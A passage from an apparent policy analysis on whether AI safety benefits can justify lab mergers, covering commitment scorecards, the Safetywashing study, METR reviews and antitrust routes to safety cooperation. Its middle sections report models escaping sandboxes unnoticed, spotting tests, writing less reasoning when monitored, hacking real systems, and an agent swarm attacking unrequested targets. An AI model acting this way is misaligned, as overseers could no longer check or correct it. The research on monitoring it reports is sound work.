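Steps that cost a company money are better evidence of its commitment to safety than its statements are, since a company that cared only about profit would be less likely to take them. But a lab that already turns away customers for safety reasons may well continue to do so even if no one buys it.

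In his reply, Amodei also said that Anthropic tries to raise standards across the industry by example, and that this works far better for a company at the frontier. Anthropic had earlier said that "you can't do safety from second place", one of several remarks and actions Amodei conceded it could have handled better. A lab that sincerely holds this view has a safety reason to stay ahead of competitors, so it would probably spend a partner's money on speed as well as safety research.

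### Scoring companies on their commitments

These are the best-known cases, which tend to be failures, so a systematic count gives a fairer picture. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024.

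They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase copied from the original text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise.

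The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%.

The sixteen companies scored worst by far on model weight security, averaging 17%, or about eight of 48 possible points across three indicators. Eleven of them, including Meta, Nvidia and Inflection, earned no points.

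The scores measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights well without describing how. Secrecy is also easier to justify for security than for most other subjects. Some commitments also suited some companies poorly, because a few signatories hardly develop models. So the 17% shows only that the public could not tell whether most companies had weak security. An authority that relied on public documents could not tell either.

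Wang and colleagues blamed much of the uncertainty on the design of the commitments, which were often vaguely worded and had no system for monitoring what companies did. They also depended on continued goodwill. After the 2024 presidential election, only a handful of the 16 companies commented publicly on whether they would stand by the pledges, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

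The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes a regular scorecard with grades from a panel of experts. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company received more than a D for its plans to keep control of future AI systems that could threaten humanity. The grades cover more than the White House scores but depend more on the panel's opinions.

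A newer approach is to assess companies from the inside. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. This is closer to what a merger authority would need because it assesses actual risk rather than published policies, but the companies took part voluntarily.

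### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

A company that cannot rely on its reputation may offer test results instead. Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure something other than general capability.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score. They took the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them all on the same scale. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the weighted mix of the 12 results along which the models differed most. If *z* is a model's result on benchmark *j* and *w* is that benchmark's weight, then:

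capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They counted correlations between −40% and 40% as weak. They also noted that capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

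| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understands long passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral rules (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Gives answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treats groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resists human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
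| Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a developer could raise its score on them simply by training a bigger model. More capable models scored worse on some other benchmarks because they were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear and knew much more that could help someone build a weapon. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, had little to do with capability.

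The difference between recognising wrong actions and avoiding them explains part of this pattern. A more capable model is better at recognising that an action is wrong, which the ETHICS benchmark tests, but that does not make it less likely to take the action. Ren and colleagues warned against relying on this distinction without measuring, because plausible arguments had often failed to predict which benchmarks correlated with capability.

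The choice of measure can change the result even for a single property, such as calibration. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A lab comparing two models could therefore report a large improvement in calibration using the Brier score and almost none using the other measure.

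### Why a rising score does not prove a benefit from a deal

Suppose a lab's model scores 70 on a truthfulness benchmark. After a deal, the lab uses its partner's chips to train a larger model that scores 80. Other labs' models of the same capability average 79. Nine of the ten points are therefore what one would expect from any model that capable, and at most one reflects anything special about the lab. Even that point might come from research the lab had planned before the deal.

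The same increase in capability probably gave the new model more knowledge about weapons. If the lab reported only the model's truthfulness score, the authority would see the improvement but not the added danger.

This objection is weaker for claims about reliability. A hospital benefits when a model invents fewer drug doses, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger model. The lab would still have to show that it could not have trained a similar model without the deal. For misuse and catastrophe, though, greater capability adds to the danger, so an authority needs evidence that better safeguards reduce the risk by more than the added capability increases it.

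The lab could provide better evidence by holding the model constant and testing it with and without its partner's safeguards. It could also use benchmarks that correlate only weakly with capability, although a weak correlation does not show that a benchmark measures anything important. Ren and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, and noted that some benchmarks had probably measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but stopped doing so as models improved. Anyone who relies on such a correlation should therefore recalculate it for current models.

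Some later evidence fits their results. Testers once needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, with the next generation. Resistance to such attacks had not been rising with capability, so this large an improvement suggests that deliberate work on safeguards can succeed. However, the testers still found a way around the rules of every system they tried.

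### What an outside reviewer could confirm

If benchmarks are easy to misread, an authority might prefer the opinion of an independent expert who has seen a lab's internal evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest example so far.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. The argument has eight parts, including claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known problems is low, and that severe unknown problems affecting a model's behaviour everywhere are very unlikely.

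Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

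If risk is low mainly because models are limited, a deal that gives a lab more chips to train more capable models weakens the main reason to expect low risk. The lab's safety research would have to improve quickly enough to provide another reason.

The reviewers wrote a fairly brief review based only on the internal version of the report, because Anthropic had engaged them before announcing the closer access that began in October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

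Other METR reviews show a similar gap between a conclusion and its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the claim but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mostly because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests.

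By the summer the margin was smaller. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Closer access gave METR more evidence but did not let the public see it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so that confidential information would not help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic's deletions mattered. METR (2026) was not paid for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

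Critics doubt that such a reviewer can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and that METR itself has disclosed its staff's strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism fairly describes METR's formal position, but METR has published conclusions that embarrassed Anthropic, so its reviews seem unlikely to be worthless.

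Anthropic's experience also shows the value of outside reviewers. During security tests, some of its models broke into real companies' systems because a test that should have run without internet access was online by mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three such incidents in July. In August, while gathering records for METR, an outside reviewer, it noticed that its search had missed some, and it then found a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records, which found no others as serious. An authority that accepted the first count would have been wrong, even though Anthropic was trying to disclose the incidents quickly and had not misled it.

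### Models that suspect a test

Tests of a model's behaviour assume that it behaves much the same way when nobody is testing it. That assumption is getting weaker. Companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some of them faster than the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had expected. Their technical paper underlies *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, an announcement published in December 2026 by AISI, which tests models before their release.

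One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any steps. Earlier models had solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor learns less from what a model writes when the model can work out more silently.

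AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

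The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The higher figure measures how well the monitor works, while the lower one also reflects the model's refusals. A company defending a merger could accurately quote whichever figure suited it, so an authority would need to ask which runs a percentage covers.

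Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is harder to correct for. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

A model's ability to detect tests can distort safety comparisons. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases where it detects no signs of a test, and never where it does. If it detects signs in half of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If an otherwise identical successor detects them in 96% of tests, testers will measure 0.4%. The lab could report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than 90%, even though customers would see no change.

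Real models are more complicated than this. A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% does not measure how misleading the results are. But nobody can yet say how large the effect is, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Comparisons between an older model and a newer one are especially vulnerable to this effect, and a company would make such a comparison to show that a deal had improved safety.

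Monitoring still works in many cases. AISI considers it useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Recent models are better at leaving out things that testers tell them not to write, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. But AISI saw no sign that this improvement would reverse by itself.

### What an authority could measure today

An authority could measure the resources behind a safety claim fairly well, using computing records to count the chip-hours a safety team used and payrolls to count its staff. Deciding what counts as safety work is harder. Ren and colleagues observed that a safety team's research is often treated as safety research whatever its content, and that training a model to give answers people prefer is largely a way to make it more useful. If a lab moved that training into its safety budget after a merger, safety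 spending would rise without any new work. An authority could reduce this problem by fixing a list of eligible projects beforehand, though spending would still measure only effort, not results.

Security controls are also fairly easy to examine. An inspector can see how many employees can copy a model's weights, whether the company logs each access, and whether hired attackers can get in. These checks are much more informative than the public documents behind the White House scores. An inspector can use them to establish that one arrangement is more secure than another, but not that either would keep out a well-funded foreign intelligence service.

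Resistance to known kinds of misuse is measurable too, for instance by how long expert testers need to get past the safeguards, or how many of a fixed set of harmful requests succeed. A single test is not enough, because safeguards can lapse. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company had to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An authority would therefore need evidence that safeguards work and that they were running throughout a period.

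Nobody can yet measure how much a deal would change the risk of catastrophe. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of models acting against their developers' intentions from "very low" to "low". These words have no agreed numerical meaning, so an authority could not use them to determine whether a deal cuts the risk by one in a million or one in a billion.

More testing would not be enough to show that catastrophic failures are very rare. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A thousand clean tests therefore rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean tests, and the tests would have to resemble the situations in which a catastrophe might begin. Testers don't know all of those situations, and a model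 that could distinguish tests from real use could pass every test and still fail in real use.

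## Whether AI companies could get the same safety benefits without a deal

Authorities give a deal no credit for a safety improvement, even a measurable one, if the companies could achieve it in a way that harms competition less. This requirement helped defeat the claims about the cancer test and the Idaho doctors, and it could decide an AI case before anyone has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

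A deal's safety benefit is what it adds beyond the best realistic alternative. Suppose a takeover would give a lab's safety team 10,000 more chips in January, and an ordinary contract would provide the same number in July. The takeover's benefit is then six months' use of those chips, while the loss of competition could last as long as the companies stay merged.

### Alternatives to each claimed benefit

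A lab that needs more computing power for safety research can rent it without signing an exclusive contract. Amazon's 2023 partnership with Anthropic was not exclusive, and Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI in 2025. A rental contract could also reserve a fixed number of chips for named safety projects. The provider could enforce that term against the lab, whereas after a takeover the same managers would control both sides.

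The provider has a better argument about price. If it spends $2 to supply an hour on a chip and charges $3, a safety team with $30 million can rent 10 million hours. A merged company could supply 15 million for the same money. This argument is much weaker when chips are scarce, because the merged company gives up a $3 sale for every hour its safety team uses. The provider could also offer the lab a discount without merging.

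Methods for testing models or detecting misuse can spread through licences, joint research and shared results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models while remaining close rivals. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on how US antitrust policy could make room for such cooperation, noted that the companies tested only public models, so neither could catch a problem before the other's release. Both companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which members, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, share some safety information.

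A lab can improve its security by paying to keep its model weights in a provider's protected data centre. Labs can also warn one another about attacks. A 2015 US law exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes.

Race pressure is harder to reduce by contract, because it depends on what rivals do. Regulation could reduce it by making every lab run the same tests, including labs that would keep racing after a merger. In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory testing and a power to block unsafe releases. By July the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wanted outside tests before release and a body that could limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

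But companies can't pass laws, so it would be unfair to call a merger unnecessary just because Congress might act one day. In September, the odds of any AI bill passing by the end of the year were slim, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Until a law passes, the obvious alternative is for the labs to agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law may prohibit that.

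### Which kinds of cooperation antitrust law allows

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, but they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se and condemn them without hearing any justification.

Felstead thought most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge, including testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and jointly building a model for safety research. But labs that discuss an unreleased model might reveal its launch date or price, which would make it easier for them to compete less. If two labs agreed not to undercut each other so that both could afford safety research, they would be fixing prices, whatever their motive.

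An agreement to pause development is the riskiest kind, because it limits what competitors produce. Felstead examined a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other labs then stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the problem and put precautions in place. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit themselves:

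| Version of the pause | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs promise one another to stop after a failed test | High; a court could find it illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with one tester, who tells all of them when to stop | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
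| Legal requirement | A law orders labs to stop | None |

The versions with the least legal risk are either weak or outside the labs' control. In a later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explained that a pause needs commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for breaking it, and that these same features would prove an illegal agreement. Even under the rule of reason, a court might reject safety as a justification, as the Supreme Court did in the engineers' case.

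OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a safer rival and start assisting that rival. If OpenAI alone decided to stop competing, there would be no agreement. But the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, so Felstead thought that carrying out the commitment could amount to an unlawful restriction of output.

### Legal protection for cooperation

Labs already have some antitrust protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to organisations that develop technical standards. Companies that notify the DOJ and FTC of a joint venture can also limit the damages they would pay to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of the usual three times that amount.

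Felstead said that joint work on testing methods would probably qualify but that a pause might not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. He suggested amending it to cover pauses that respond to specific dangers and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. He also supported a draft law, modelled on the cybersecurity exemption, that would let labs share information about frontier models' risks.

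In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. By mid-September the bill had become part of an annual defence bill, Claims Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the matter.

Companies can also ask the agencies about a proposed arrangement before they act. The DOJ can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge the arrangement, and the FTC can issue a similar advisory opinion. A favourable answer from either reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since customers and state governments can still sue.

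General guidance would help companies that don't want to seek an opinion on every project. From 2000, the DOJ and FTC had joint guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which included legal "safety zones" for collaborations very unlikely to harm competition. A research project could qualify if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. In an industry of five similar labs, a project by two might have qualified, but one by all five would not have.

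The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024 and began preparing new ones in February 2026. Felstead reported in June that several comments asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI labs. He wanted the new guidance to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. In November, experts were still asking for guidance on safety cooperation.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes already leave labs more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. If he is right, it is harder for a company to claim that it needs a merger to do that work.

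### The request for permission to slow down

That debate began on 12 September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down how quickly they make models more capable. Amodei was worried that AI was increasingly building its own successors. He also cited an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if labs spent it making models safer.

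Amodei proposed three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a passage of the essay quoted by Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, he wrote that the government could "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation. One way would be a narrow antitrust waiver for conversations about safety.

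Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that labs needed to "pace the frontier", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), he also suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon and that companies should put competition aside to deal with the risks.

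Two days later Altman went further than Amodei, writing that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin, though he welcomed federal safety rules (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*). On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this to airlines' cooperation on safety (Claims Journal).

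An authority could use Lehane's statement in a merger review. If OpenAI can work on safety with its closest rivals while they stay independent, it will struggle to argue that it must buy one of them to do so. Amodei's position is more useful to merging companies, because he thinks rivals can't safely agree on some things without permission. But these include limits on the pace of development, which would reduce race pressure, and that is the benefit authorities are least willing to credit under merger law.

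The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded on the day Lehane spoke, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the regulations would keep new competitors out. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, noted that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI developer, called the proposal "a cartel by another name", Yildirim reported. As a competitor, Gomez has an obvious interest in the outcome, but he would also have to follow standards that larger labs had written.

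On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that they agreed to slow down. The consumers want triple damages and an injunction. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint relies on the companies' public statements and press reports, and treats Amodei's essay as an offer that the others accepted. The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The consumers may well lose, since executives can agree in public that the industry should slow down without agreeing to do it together. Still, the lawsuit shows that agency approval would not have been enough to protect the labs.

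Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in Washington Monthly in October. The Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect established companies from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By then companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about what Law360 called a broad exemption, although Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow one.

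Labs can't get a waiver in the EU. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to Constantin. A lab would have to judge for itself whether an agreement to slow down met the conditions of Article 101(3).

The critics' suspicions should apply even more to a merger. Labs that agree to delay releases can still compete on price, and they can end the agreement once the danger has passed. A merger would end all competition between them, probably permanently.

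### What antitrust experts advised

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer, published in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was that labs need no exemption but that guidance from the agencies would help. Some suggested business review letters, and one wanted the agencies to answer requests promptly. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. One was open to an exemption because coordination without clear rules risked a "slippery slope".

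In the reply most relevant to mergers, an expert objected to weighing lost competition against benefits such as safety. The expert thought the engineers' case arguably ruled this out, and called such balancing "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". Accepting safety as an excuse could also lead companies to claim many other social benefits. Another contributor warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Alternatives to a merger therefore also call for caution, because large labs could write a common safety standard that small ones can't afford to meet.

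This is weak evidence of what antitrust experts generally believe. The Chamber chose the contributors and quoted only seven replies, all anonymous, so readers can't check whether any of the experts advise AI companies. It also asked about agreements, not mergers.

### When a contract may not be enough

Some of the best arguments for a merger come from the limits of contracts. One problem, which the European Commission already recognises, is secrecy. To help fix another lab's safeguards, engineers need to know exactly how those safeguards fail, and that may reveal a lot about how the model works. A contract can forbid the engineers to use this knowledge in their own company's products, but the other lab might never be able to prove a breach. If one company owned both labs, they would have no reason to hide these failures from each other.

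A partner may also fear exploitation. Suppose a provider is considering building a $2 billion high-security data centre designed for one lab's models. After the provider built it, the lab could threaten to leave unless the provider cut its price. If no one else could use the centre, the provider would have to accept any price that covered its running costs, and it might never recover the $2 billion. A provider that foresaw this might refuse to build. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and common ownership can solve it.

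Other arrangements can do this too. The lab could pay part of the cost in advance or promise a minimum payment for several years. The problem is also smaller if other customers could use the centre, which seems likely for most of the chips and buildings.

A third weakness of agreements to slow down is that each lab has a large incentive to break them, and it is technically difficult to verify that the others are complying, as Felstead acknowledged. A merged company can see what both of its labs are doing, but not what other companies' labs are doing. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed might solve much of this problem without a merger. If the same evaluators worked inside several labs, they could check whether each was keeping its promises without showing any lab another's secrets. Anthropic has already let METR's staff in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar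 access. It is unknown whether such access would be enough to enforce a slowdown.

The companies could cite antitrust law as a reason to merge. If two rivals can't lawfully agree to delay releasing their models, a merger might be the only way to coordinate a delay, because a single company can set its own release dates. In a narrow sense, this would make the benefit merger-specific. But any group of companies that wanted to form a cartel could make the same argument, and an authority would have good reason to refuse credit for a restriction that the Sherman Act forbids. If Congress permitted the agreement, the companies would no longer need to merge to coordinate the delay.

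### What a company would have to show

The most persuasive evidence would be a record of failed attempts to get the same benefits another way, from before the companies planned the deal. This could include a licence that one lab offered and the other refused, or a joint project that stalled because engineers would not share what they knew. A company that says antitrust risk kept it from cooperating should be able to show that it asked the DOJ for a business review letter, or that its lawyers advised against a specific proposal. General nervousness about lawsuits would be much weaker evidence, particularly from a company that already works with its rivals.

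The company would also have to show that common ownership would remove the obstacle and that no lesser arrangement would. If two labs couldn't agree on the price of a safety tool, a merger would settle the dispute, but a better offer would too. The case for a merger would be stronger if a lab refused to show a rival how its safeguards fail. The company would still have to explain why an independent tester couldn't examine both labs' safeguards, or why the company couldn't buy only the unit that makes the safety tool.

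The authority then has to measure any remaining benefit against the best of these alternatives. Suppose a lab's own tests find 50 of every 100 serious flaws in its models before release. Exchanging tests with a rival would raise this to 65, sharing an independent tester to 80, and merging to 90. The authority should credit the merger with only ten more flaws found, because the shared tester would find the other 80. The companies would claim 40 by comparing the merger with the lab's own tests.

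## How a safety claim could be checked and enforced

A company might convince an authority that a merger would let it find an extra ten of every 100 serious flaws, and then never run the extra tests. To credit such a benefit, an authority needs a way to test the claim before the deal and hold the company to it afterwards. Competition authorities already do most of this in other industries.

### From the claim to the outcome

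| Step | Current status |
|---|---|
| Companies explain how the deal produces the benefit, and from what baseline | CMA already asks for the explanation; an audited safety baseline is a proposal |
| Authority reads documents written before the deal | In use |
| Independent experts test the claim | In use in other industries; a proposal for AI safety |
| Authority compares the deal with the no-deal case | In use |
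| Companies make binding commitments | In use in other industries; a proposal for AI safety |
| Authority reviews the results | Authorities monitor compliance; checking whether safety improved is a proposal |

The CMA asks companies to explain their efficiencies in detail when they formally notify a merger, and it gives less weight to evidence that arrives late. It also says that claiming efficiencies does not imply that the companies accept the deal is harmful, which removes one reason for them to keep quiet about benefits. A safety claim would also need a baseline. If a lab promises to double its security staff, an auditor should count the existing staff before the deal closes, because the number is harder to reconstruct later.

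Besides board papers, the CMA considers other documents from before the deal, including the buyer's valuation of the target and its plans for combining the businesses. If the valuation is based on the lab releasing four models a year instead of two, a promise of longer testing before each release would be hard to believe. The CMA may also consider pressures that could stop a company from delivering a benefit, such as short-term profit targets.

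After independent experts test the claim, the authority subtracts any benefit that would have occurred without the deal. If a lab promises 50 new security engineers but had already budgeted for 20, the deal adds at most 30.

The CMA may believe that a benefit is possible but doubt that the companies will deliver it, or deliver it in time. If the benefit would be large enough to prevent the harm to competition, a remedy that secures it might resolve the CMA's concerns.

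The final review could repeat the original technical tests two or three years later and publish the results. A poor result could then count against the buyer in its next merger.

### Who could assess the claim

The CMA could consult the UK's AI Security Institute, which probably has the most suitable experience for checking safety claims. The institute publishes much of its research. The Enterprise Act lets the CMA share companies' confidential information when this helps the CMA do its job.

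AISI's independence is less certain. It is part of the government's science and technology department, whose ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain. The government set it up without statutory powers, so it has depended on labs' cooperation to test their models. Labs might cooperate less if they expected AISI to pass unfavourable findings to the CMA. In a merger review, though, companies that want credit for a safety claim have a good reason to let AISI test it.

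The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. It is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a White House office recently began informally supervising it. The Defense Department advised the FTC on the rocket venture, so a federal body can advise on a merger. But if CAISSI did so now, the White House might influence its advice, and outsiders would have little published work to check it against.

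The standards it might apply are not public either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, describes another White House plan, under which the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. It would have plenty of expertise, but its members could include the merging companies and the rivals who might want the merger blocked.

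The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than AISI or CAISI. It supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand documents and evaluate models itself. It is also part of the European Commission, so the Commission's merger officials can consult it internally. Confidentiality rules limit what the two can exchange. For example, the Merger Regulation allows information from a merger review to be used only in that review, so the AI Office could not use that information to prepare a separate case against the lab. Companies can waive some of these protections.

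The AI Office is no more independent of the Commission than the merger officials are. If the Commission's leaders wanted a European AI champion, both might feel the same pressure.

An authority could reduce its dependence on these bodies by also appointing a private evaluator. A formal role in the merger remedy would make the evaluator's access more secure than METR's, which Anthropic can end at any time, because the merging company would have promised the authority to provide it. The evaluator should also publish enough of its method for others to repeat the tests. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and the same applies to an official body's opinion of a lab.

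### How Vodafone and Three made a promised benefit binding

In 2023 Vodafone and Three, two of Britain's four mobile network operators, agreed to merge their British businesses. Both were smaller than their rivals, EE and Virgin Media O2. From 2019 to 2021 they earned average returns of about 2% and 1% on capital that cost 7.8%, according to figures in *The Vodafone-Three Merger* (2026), a Frontier Economics report that Vodafone commissioned. The companies argued that by sharing masts, radio spectrum and customers, they could build a much better 5G network than either could alone.

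The CMA found that the merger would substantially lessen competition for both ordinary customers and the virtual operators that rent capacity on the networks. But it concluded that the planned network would strengthen competition in the long run. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2024), the CMA expected the extra capacity and quality to prevent price rises eventually, but not in the first few years.

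The CMA therefore cleared the deal in December 2024 on the condition that the merged company carry out its eight-year network plan. For the first three years, while the benefits were still small, the company also had to cap selected tariffs and offer virtual operators pre-set prices and terms. In their *Parties response to the notice of possible remedies* (2024), the companies had themselves proposed making the network plan legally binding.

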